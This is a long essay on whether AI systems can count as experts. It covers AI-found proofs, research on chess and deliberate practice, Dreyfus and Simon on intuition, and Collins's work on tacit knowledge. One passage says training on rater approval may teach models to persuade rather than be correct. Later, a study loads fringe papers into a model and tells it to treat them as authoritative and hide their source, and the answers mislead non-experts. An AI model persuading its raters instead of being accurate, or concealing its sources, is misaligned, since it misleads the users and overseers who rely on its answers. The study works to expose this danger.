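For many optimization problems, computer scientists have fast methods that get within a certain distance of the best answer. The proof implies that getting even slightly closer is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. People had posed the problem and spent two decades on partial results, but the AI came up with the construction. OpenAI released a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

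The second example is a counterexample concerning the invariant subspace problem. An operator linearly transforms each vector in a space into another. A rotation of three-dimensional space, for example, keeps every vector along its axis on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In the 1970s, Per Enflo built an operator without one, but on a more general kind of space, so the question for Hilbert spaces stayed open.

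Anthropic posted a five-page paper on December 2 that builds such an operator on a Hilbert space, so the answer is no. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper is signed by Claude. Specialists have had little time to assess its ideas. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, came in November, between these two results, and was also found with AI.

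Experts have already learned from some of the autumn's proofs. After OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). You usually can't simplify a proof without seeing what makes it work, so the researchers must have quickly found the ideas in the AI's proof.

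It doesn't follow that the machine understood those ideas. Biologists learned a way of editing genes by studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, but nobody thinks bacteria understand genetics. Their defense evolved because, out of a vast number of variations, the ones that worked survived. An AI that produces many candidate proofs and keeps the ones that pass a checker may be doing something similar.

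But evolution can reward partial success, since a slightly better defence saves some bacteria. A proof checker only tests whether a step is valid, and nearly all valid steps in mathematics lead nowhere useful. To find a long proof, a system must be able to tell which steps are promising, and we would call that ability a large part of a mathematician's understanding of the subject.

Another test would be to question the system about its own result. Mathematicians have known since 1954 that every compact operator, roughly one that is close to finite-dimensional, has an invariant subspace. Someone who understood the new counterexample could identify where the construction would fail if the operator had to be compact. If the model can do this too, and can answer similar questions, it is hard to say what it doesn't understand about the proof.

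*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) draws on an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao raises a different concern. Tao compares AI to a helicopter that takes mathematicians straight to their destination. On the slower route, with its dead ends, they would also learn what their tools can do and how different areas of mathematics connect. Tao also complains that AI tools don't accurately report how confident they are in an answer.

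Tao made these remarks months before the autumn proofs. Formal checking largely deals with the complaint about confidence, at least for results that somebody has formalised. The journey is still missing, although published human proofs usually leave out the dead ends too. But a human author has been through them and can tell a student why the obvious approach fails. So Tao's remark is mainly about what *we* understand, and a machine could understand its proof perfectly well while leaving us with little more than the answer.

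### Would human experts pass?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly can also use it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, though its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The author is probably right about specialists, since an economist who can define a dominant strategy can nearly always recognise one.

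Kepler would have failed the orbit test. He wrongly thought that the sun swept the planets around with a force that weakened in simple proportion to distance. Yet he was the greatest expert on orbits of his time, so failing to recover Newton's law doesn't show that a network isn't an expert on orbits.

Doctors have also cured diseases whose causes they misunderstood. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that oranges and lemons cure scurvy, but he blamed the disease largely on damp air that blocked perspiration. Nobody knew about vitamin C, so when the British navy later switched from lemons to limes, which contain much less of it, doctors couldn't explain why scurvy came back on polar expeditions. Lind was an expert by ordinary standards even though he didn't understand why his cure worked, but people later died because his successors didn't understand it either.

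Nobody can give a person the Go test that KataGo took. The attacking program played an enormous number of games against KataGo, which never learned from its losses. A professional would notice the trick after a game or two. But if you could stop her from learning and play her millions of times, you might well find some bizarre strategy that always beat her.

Experts miss strange things in their own domains. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last case. Twenty radiologists didn't see it. They were looking for something else, which explains the mistake well, so we don't conclude that they fail to understand lungs.

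In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, who can't tell us what they know. As one warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out correct answers with his hoof. Hans failed when a psychologist arranged for questioners who didn't know the answers, because he had been responding to tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number.

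Such controls can make a test fairer, but they only help with failures that somebody thinks to look for. Colleagues can usually say which scans are likely to fool a radiologist, whereas strong Go players had studied superhuman programs' games for years before anyone noticed the programs' problem with rings of stones.

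## Expertise as skill built by practice

Radiologists and chess grandmasters take years to become skilled, and many psychologists who study expertise have tried to explain what happens in those years. If practice is part of what expertise is, a machine can't be an expert without something that counts as practice. But practice may only be how people usually become experts, in which case a machine might become one another way.

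### What chess masters see

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players think. The masters considered better moves than the weaker players, but they didn't consider more moves or look further ahead. De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away, and asked them to rebuild it. Masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares.

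Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. The master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. (The master complained that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange. On positions without this problem he got 81% right, compared with 49% and 33% for the others.)

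When the pieces were then scattered over the board at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's memory was better only for positions like those in real games.

Chase and Simon explained chess masters' memory for positions with "chunks", groups of pieces remembered as single items. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, perhaps five. If a master remembers 20 pieces, each item must contain about four of them, such as a king behind a familiar row of pawns. A beginner has to remember the same pieces one at a time. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows at least 50,000 such patterns and needs about ten years to learn them.

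Stronger chess players remember random boards slightly better than weaker ones, so the finding that went into the textbooks isn't quite right. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more of the random boards than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had one player at each level. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, goes with remembering about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. The small advantage on random boards supports the chunk theory, because someone who knows more patterns should find more of them there by accident.

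### How much practice explains

Ericsson thought the kind of practice mattered as well as the number of years. He defined deliberate practice as structured activity done explicitly to improve performance, such as working alone on a difficult passage that a teacher has assigned. Playing for fun or performing for money doesn't count. In 1993 he and two colleagues reported that the best young violinists and pianists they studied had practised alone for an average of around 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands of hours more than less accomplished players. They concluded that practice could largely account for differences in how good people eventually become.

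Later estimates are mostly lower. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives corrected figures from an analysis of 88 studies. Practice explained 14% of the variation in performance overall. It explained 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that many of these studies had measured something else, such as nurses' hours in lectures or the training of whole teams. They kept only 14 of the 88 studies and arrived at 61%. Much of that number comes from a correction for bad memory. People have to recall how much they practised decades ago, and errors in their answers make the link with performance look weaker than it is. The correlation in the 14 studies was 0.54. To get the share of variation explained,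 you square the correlation and divide by the reliability of each measure (1 would be perfect):

- with a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance: 0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) = 61%
- with a reliability of 0.8 for both: 0.54² / (0.8 × 0.8) = 46%

Ericsson and Harwell used a reliability of 0.6 for measures of practice, though Ericsson's earlier papers had put it at 0.7 or higher. Without any correction for measurement error, practice explains 29% of the variance in performance.

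These percentages measure differences between people, so they can't show whether someone could become an expert without practice. Everyone might need thousands of hours, yet practice could explain none of the differences in skill if the slowest learners practised the most. Members of one chess club in Buenos Aires reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach master level. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had spent years playing socially rather than trying to improve. They also describe older professional pianists who played no better than young experts, despite having practised alone for about 58,000 hours on average, compared with the young experts' 18,000. Much of the older pianists' practice had only maintained their existing skill.

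### Five stages

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, described the same journey from the learner's side. They thought people usually pass through five stages:

1. A *novice* follows rules about things anyone can recognise. A new nurse calls the doctor when a patient's temperature passes a set number.
2. An *advanced beginner* also uses cues that only experience teaches, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain.
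3. A *competent* performer chooses a plan, which makes some details matter and others not, and starts to mind how it turns out.
4. A *proficient* performer sees at once what is going on, but still has to work out what to do.
5. An *expert* in a familiar situation sees what to do as well, and does it without deliberating.

On this account, an expert hasn't learned the novice's rules so well that she applies them very fast. She has stopped using them.

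Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the evidence for the stages is mostly anecdotal. They also point out that physicists think about problems *more* abstractly as they become experts, and that the same person can be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another. To show that experts don't need to calculate, the Dreyfus brothers had a chess master play while adding numbers read aloud to him. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker player. But in larger, controlled experiments, similar distractions made players choose substantially worse moves.

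Gobet later accused the brothers of claiming that experts never search ahead. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, reply that he ignored the qualifier in the brothers' claim, which was that experts don't solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". The brothers' book also has a section on what experts do when they are unsure. The reply is fair, but it means the theory explains less about chess, since nearly every game between masters reaches a point where a player has to calculate.

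### Simon against Dreyfus

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, and Hubert Dreyfus, its best-known critic, agreed that intuition is fast, works like perception and takes a lot of practice, but they disagreed about what it is. Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, the expert has stored a huge number of patterns, each with a suggested action that comes to mind when she meets the pattern again. A computer program can also store patterns, recognize them and retrieve the actions attached to them.

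Dreyfus replied that a chess position contains many chunks. If each one suggests a move, something has to choose between them, and Simon's theory didn't explain what. He thought that experts take in the position as a whole, which programs that work by rules and search can't do, so such programs would never play at expert level. (Gobet and Chassy's own theory tries to meet the first point. Some chunks grow into larger "templates" with slots for the details that vary, so a master can take in most of a board as one familiar type of position.)

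Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov refuted the prediction about programs but left the description of people intact, because Deep Blue won by examining an enormous number of positions, which de Groot had found masters don't do.

Neural networks trained on examples did more to change the dispute, because they could let a machine make quick judgements without anyone writing the rules. The Dreyfus brothers considered this in the 1980s. By 1992 Hubert had decided that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail", though in 2004 Stuart was more hopeful about networks that learn by trial and reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way in 2017, had a network that took in the whole board and estimated who was winning and which moves looked promising, and it contained no list matching patterns to moves.

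In that respect the network is closer to what Dreyfus described. But it is also a computer program whose judgements come from regularities in earlier games, which is the part of Simon's view that Dreyfus most wanted to deny. Simon's claim that a machine could have something like intuition has held up well. He may also still be right that people store separate patterns, since this explains the recall experiments, but quick expert judgement evidently doesn't require such a store.

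AlphaGo Zero is also relevant to Gobet's complaint that the Dreyfus brothers neglected calculation. Without search, its network played about as well as the program that beat the European champion in 2015. Adding search made it more than 2,000 Elo points stronger.

### When to trust an intuition

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. At first the nurses in one study couldn't say how they knew. A stockbroker can feel just as sure about a share and have no skill at all. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to say what separates the two cases. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters, so they expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions:

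- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, signs that really do go with what happens next.
- The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

The nurse meets both conditions, but stockbrokers and long-range political forecasters fail the first. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition comes from skill, because intuitions can feel the same with or without skill behind them.

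Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

The first condition also applies to machines, since no amount of training can reveal a pattern that isn't there. But machines can use weaker patterns than people can. Kahneman and Klein think this helps explain why simple formulas often beat professionals.

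Some kinds of training meet the second condition better than others. A chess program that trains by playing itself gets the result of every game. A model that writes formal proofs can have each one checked for validity. In its first stage of training, a language model gets feedback on every word, but the feedback shows only which word the writer used, not whether the sentence was true. Later training often rewards answers that people rate highly. When the raters can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, this training may make the model better at persuading them.

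Machines can also end up in the typhoid doctor's position. The computer scientist Rich Caruana has described a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because the hospital had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

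We should therefore expect a language model's judgements to be most trustworthy in areas like programming and mathematics, where we can check answers without relying on a rater's opinion.

### Self-play

AlphaZero's training looks a lot like practice. It began by playing chess against itself almost at random. Before each move, it used its network's rough judgements to guide a search through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the game's result. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. Chase and Simon describe something similar in people, whose slow, conscious reasoning becomes fast perception over years of practice.

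AlphaZero trained against itself, so its opponent was always exactly as good as it was, which a human player would find hard to arrange. It had no teacher, and nobody picked out weaknesses for it to work on, so strictly speaking, its training wasn't deliberate practice. AlphaZero also needed far more games than a person does, playing about 44 million games of chess in training, while somebody who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. It learned very little from each game, and training took only a few hours because thousands of specialised chips were playing at once.

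Requiring experts to have practised doesn't exclude AlphaZero. But if you copy the finished program onto another computer, the copy plays exactly as well as the original without ever having played a game, and it would be odd to call only one of them an expert.

### A surgeon's skill in a pill

We can ask the same question about a person. Imagine that a florist takes a pill at bedtime and wakes up with a surgeon's skill. Her brain and hands now work just as they would if she had been operating for fifteen years, although she has never held a scalpel. Is she an expert surgeon?

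Hambrick and colleagues define expertise as a person's measurable level of performance, and call it uncontroversial that people acquire expertise only gradually. But the florist is an expert by their definition, so gradual learning is how people get expertise rather than part of what it is. This seems right. If her first 500 operations went as well as the best surgeon's, including those with unexpected complications, it would be strange for a patient to turn her down because of the pill. And we would still call a surgeon an expert if she forgot all her years of training but could operate as well as ever.

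Kahneman and Klein say that without a chance to learn, a valid intuition could only come from luck or magic. Someone who thinks expertise requires practice could use this against the florist, or could reply that somebody must have practised, since the makers of the pill presumably copied a real surgeon. The copied chess program has a history of this second kind too. Suppose instead that the pill was a headache tablet that went wrong in the factory and gave her the skill by coincidence. She was lucky to get the skill, but unlike an investor who has merely been lucky, she doesn't rely on luck each time she operates. When a vessel bleeds, she clamps it because she can see where the blood is coming from, as any other surgeon would.

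The surgeon's lack of training would still matter to other people. On the first morning nobody would have any reason to let her operate, and by Kahneman and Klein's conditions we would be right not to trust her. But training matters here as evidence of skill, and a record of her operations could replace it. She would also have no past patients to remember, so she couldn't tell you how the last person with your condition got on. That is a real gap in her knowledge, but remembering past patients is a fairly small part of being a surgeon.

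### Care and commitment

The Dreyfus brothers thought learners have to become emotionally involved in how things turn out to get beyond competence. Rousse and Scapini (2026) build on this in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. They think human expertise is turning into the ability to direct AI systems, judge their work and answer for it. Delivering software, for example, amounts to a promise that it will work, and that you will repair it and make amends if it doesn't. Care, in their sense, is more a matter of how well you look after such commitments than a feeling.

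The main example is Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain, who had three months to build a revenue-reporting system with software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote the code. It sometimes returned figures for a whole year when she had asked for particular days, and she caught the mistakes because she could compare the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts.

Care is hard to treat as part of expertise because people can have one without the other. A brilliant surgeon may be indifferent to her patients and blame the nurses whenever something goes wrong. She is a bad colleague and perhaps a bad doctor, but other surgeons will still want to watch her operate. A safecracker can be an expert and be accountable to nobody. Caring about results probably helps people to *become* experts, because it keeps them practising and makes their mistakes bother them. In that case care,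 much like practice, is a way of acquiring expertise, and a machine that got the skill without it would be in the florist's position.

Rousse and Scapini could reply that they are describing what we need from the people we depend on, which is more than skill. They concede that whether AI systems will ever handle commitments convincingly is an empirical question, but say that even then we shouldn't hand over responsibility completely, because people need somebody to argue with and complain to. That may be a good reason to keep a human surgeon in charge, but it doesn't show that the machine beside her is less skilled.

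The worry about beginners doesn't depend on how we define expertise. Maya could check ChatGPT's figures because she had spent fifteen years doing restaurant accounts. If companies give the junior work to AI, fewer people will get that practice, and there is no pill that can replace it.

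## Expertise as membership of a community

Surgeons know much that they have never written down. Some of it is about cutting and stitching, and some is about other surgeons, such as whose results to trust and which new techniques are already going out of favour. People usually learn such things by spending years among specialists, and the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that becoming an expert largely consists of doing so. If he is right, a machine that has only read what specialists publish lacks a large part of their expertise.

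### The laser that wouldn't work

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Collins's best-known example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and many other laboratories wanted to build one. According to *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), somebody who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. But Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that anybody who worked only from written articles failed, ending up with something that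 looked like a laser but produced no beam.

The problem was the length of the wire that carried a pulse of current to the laser's top electrode from a capacitor about the size of a car battery. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire long. A long wire has high inductance, meaning that it opposes sudden changes in current, and this stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser copied its layout, in which the capacitor was mounted upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, so they could succeed without knowing that its length mattered.

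Physicists later understood the problem and wrote it down, so this piece of knowledge didn't have to stay tacit. Other pieces are harder to put into words, which is why Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't, perhaps because nobody has realised that it matters. The short wire is an example.
- *Somatic*, or bodily, tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we can't say how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
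- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living there. A cyclist needs it to judge from a driver's glance whether he is going to let her through.

Collins thinks that only collective tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for machines. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), he holds that relational knowledge can become explicit and that machines can reproduce bodily knowledge, but that collective knowledge will stay tacit for the foreseeable future. New relational knowledge keeps appearing, though, because each new device or technique brings details that nobody has written down yet.

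### Talking like a physicist

In Collins (2016), *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, an expert is someone who has become fluent in how a group talks and acts, mostly by spending time in it. Expertise doesn't have to be rare, so every native speaker of English is an expert in English. It doesn't require true beliefs either, and Collins accepts that someone can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy.

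Calling an astrologer an expert is reasonable if it means that the astrologer knows how astrologers think and what they would say about your birth chart. But it gives you no reason to believe the astrologer's predictions. Fluency in a group's ways is worth relying on only if the group knows something, and you can't use the definition to find out whether it does.

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish two forms of specialist expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a specialist community's work and add to it. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the community's talk without the ability to do its work. Collins developed the second idea from his experience with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from violent events such as colliding black holes. He first interviewed them in 1972 and spent much of the decade from the mid-1990s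 at their conferences. He couldn't do their calculations or build their equipment, but he found he could discuss technical questions with them and make sensible judgements.

He thinks this ability is very common. The manager of a large physics project has to choose between technologies she has never worked on. Even the physicists who build the detectors each do only one or two of the many jobs involved, and they understand the rest by talking to one another.

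How far can talk alone take you? In Collins and Evans (2015), *Expertise Revisited I*, the strong interactional hypothesis is that somebody with the most interactional expertise possible could do as well as a contributory expert in any test that used only language. A person who had been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could, in principle, understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just from long conversations with players. (She still couldn't play it. The claim is about understanding and judgement.)

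Collins and Evans didn't really believe this when they began testing it on blind people in 2007, and they were surprised not to find where it failed. But the hypothesis is very hard to test. Someone who fails may not have talked to enough experts, and someone who passes may have learned some of what she knows in another way.

### The imitation games

Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence on a parlour game in which a judge puts written questions to a woman and to a man pretending to be a woman. Collins and Evans use the game to test people. Blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted, whereas most sighted people seldom talk with the blind. So blind people should be better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. They were, by a margin Collins gives as 86% to 13%.

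Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, none of them mathematical, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two mistook his answers for the physicist's.

In about 2015 Collins tried again with a larger test, because he had been going to only about one meeting a year and thought his expertise had faded. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test, which had eight questions, such as whether detectors could separate two signals that arrived one second apart. Without being told who had written each answer, markers scored it from 1 to 4, so the highest possible total was 32.

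| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. One had heard talks on the subject for years and sat on committees that reviewed it. Yet the physicists judged that these colleagues did little better than the social scientists, so a general training in physics was no substitute for time with this group. Very few people took part, and the first game excluded mathematics and with it much of what physicists do, but it would still be hard to explain Collins's scores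 as bluffing.

On a question about why anyone would build a detector underground, Collins mistakenly thought that the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered much more. Collins blames the mistake on his loss of contact with the group. But he also quotes a 2011 review article that describes the newer view, so he could have avoided the mistake by reading.

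Collins also no longer knew many of the people in the field, and reading would have helped less with that. In September 2015, when the physicists picked up what became the first confirmed gravitational wave, he saved 104 of their emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, the physicist agreed, but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take the argument.

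### Does fluency need a body?

Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of artificial intelligence who with his brother described five stages of skill, argued in 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. The AI researcher Doug Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently.

Collins sided with Lenat, with a qualification. He argued that a community needs bodies, because there would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis, but that once the talk exists, an individual can learn it without playing. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back and a sense of up and down, so she was nothing like a computer. Collins (2020) says in *Interactional Imogen* that Dreyfus also had to claim that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

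By then Collins had partly changed his mind. Cats and dogs grow up around human talk but never learn to speak, so exposure to language can't be enough. A learner also needs a suitable brain, and human brains evolved along with human bodies. He allowed that a machine that worked like a human brain might learn from conversation alone.

Language models are a problem for both Collins and Dreyfus. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream", but systems without bodies now write fluently about tennis and nearly everything else. Dreyfus could say that they get their fluency from text written by people with bodies, but Madeleine got hers in the same way. If a person can come to understand a practice through language alone, as the strong interactional hypothesis says, it isn't obvious why a language model couldn't. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis but denies that models have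 this kind of expertise has to explain what talking to experts provides that reading what they write doesn't.

### The argument from spoken talk

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, offer an explanation. Their argument is about the research front, the part of a science where specialists are still working out what to believe:

1. To judge which new ideas to take seriously, scientists at a research front need collective tacit knowledge.
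2. They get this knowledge mostly through spoken talk within small, closed groups.
3. Language models learn from written text and have no access to that talk.
4. So language models lack the knowledge that these judgements require.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If scientists get the knowledge *mostly* by talking, there may be another way to get it, just as practice is the usual way to become a surgeon but perhaps not the only one.

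Their main example is a paper that Collins sent to several gravitational-wave physicists. Its author, a physics professor, argued that detectors of the standard type, in which light travels through a vacuum, couldn't detect the waves. One physicist said that the man clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. None of them wanted to study it further. Collins put together eight reasons:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
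2. The style was wrong in ways that are hard to specify.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article, or a similar one by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and the time for such attacks had passed.

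Collins supplied the first reason himself, and the physicists gave the other seven. Collins and Thorne consider nearly all of them tacit. But the physicists could state their reasons when Collins asked, and most of these concern things that can be at least partly traced in written records. A language model with a search tool can look up a journal, an author's publications and the people who cite them.

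It is harder to know how much weight to give each reason. The physicists knew that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, and they sometimes made exceptions. Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, got a hearing for his claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. By 1996, though, his reputation had fallen so low that Collins could find nobody else who had read Weber's new paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looks respectable, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of arXiv, the server where physicists post their papers.

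That screening program was much cruder than a current language model, so its failure is weak evidence of what models can do. A model today could also find Collins's published account of what physicists thought of Weber. But nobody could have read that account in 1996, when a scientist had to decide whether to spend a week on the paper.

### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne grant that engineers improve the models, but think that many sudden gains in apparent cleverness come from people writing down solutions that the models then absorb. They tested this by altering a famous puzzle.

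In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You choose a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets you switch. You should, because the car has a 1/3 chance of being behind your first door and a 2/3 chance of being behind the remaining one. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models got this right.

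In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the Monty Hall game with boxes. All 20 answers were that the contestant should switch. Several answers included the apocalypse, but only as a detail that made no difference. Fourteen people also replied, and Collins and Thorne kept ten of the replies. All ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

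The comparison wasn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne first explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the people, which made the change easier to notice. They also left out two replies that gave no reasons, one of which was simply "yes", and two from people who disputed the original solution. Still, the contrast between ten out of ten and none out of 20 is too big for this to explain entirely. The models apparently answered the familiar puzzle instead of the changed one.

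New human writing may not be the only way to fix the problem. Collins himself tried a version that probably few people had written about, in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they don't know how.

They also predict that models will soon solve the apocalypse puzzle because people will have discussed it. But a model that had become better at reasoning would solve it too, so success on the old puzzle can't show which explanation is right. A better test would give new models a new puzzle each time, before anyone had published it. (The models from April 2025 are now old, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones.)

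### Teaching a model fringe science

In another study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues deliberately gave a model bad sources. The sources were papers from viXra, a server for work outside the scientific mainstream. Two physicists chose ten papers about gravitational waves and ten about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The researchers loaded each set into a version of GPT-5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal their source.

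The physicists then marked answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary GPT-5.1 averaged about 7.9 and the altered version about 1.4. The altered version said, for example, that the waves exist but aren't ripples in spacetime. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and the researchers who weren't physicists say they couldn't have spotted the difference without help.

This is a real danger for anyone who uses a system without knowing how it was set up. But the model was instructed not to try to tell fringe science from mainstream science, so this doesn't show that it can't. The ordinary version gave mainstream answers to the same questions, although the questions were about settled matters rather than the research front.

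Two informal tests in the same study are more relevant. In one, the researchers asked several models to write up the discovery of a merger between a black hole 1,000 times as heavy as the sun and a neutron star ten times as heavy. Only one or two models pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns. None pointed out that the LIGO detectors couldn't pick up such a system because its waves' frequency would be too low. In the other test, some models made bizarre suggestions about how to detect an unusual type of wave, which apparently depended on turning a detector several kilometres long, something nobody can do.

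A gravitational-wave physicist would presumably have objected at once. But the maximum mass of a neutron star is in textbooks, so a lack of access to physicists' conversations doesn't explain why the models missed it. They had also been asked to write a paper, and may have gone along with a false premise that they could have rejected if asked about it. The test therefore shows that the models failed to use written knowledge when they needed it, which is a different weakness from the one in the argument.

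### Models that join the conversation

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a model can hold tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it produces the behavior the rule describes, even though the rule isn't written out there. It isn't enough for the system to behave as if it followed the rule. A program that tells cats from dogs might use their ears or their pupils, and if both always give the same answer, you can't tell from its results which one it uses.

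Budding's main example is an experiment in which researchers changed a model's internal link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to point to Berlin instead. Afterwards, the model's answers also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The changed link affected answers to related questions, as knowledge of the tower's location would. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and acknowledges that some philosophers wouldn't call such an internal state knowledge.

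If Budding is right, a model can hold more than the sentences people have written. But Collins and Thorne's argument can still hold, because it is mainly about access. A model might be very good at acquiring tacit knowledge and still not know what physicists said over lunch yesterday about a new result.

That access is changing now that models take part in laboratories' daily work. If a laboratory lets a model read its messages, notes and meeting transcripts, the model gets some of the talk that never reaches a journal. Collins and Thorne treat emails between people who know one another as a continuation of conversation. They also imagine a model joining the gravitational-wave physicists and learning as Collins did. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins also lacked one when he passed as a physicist.

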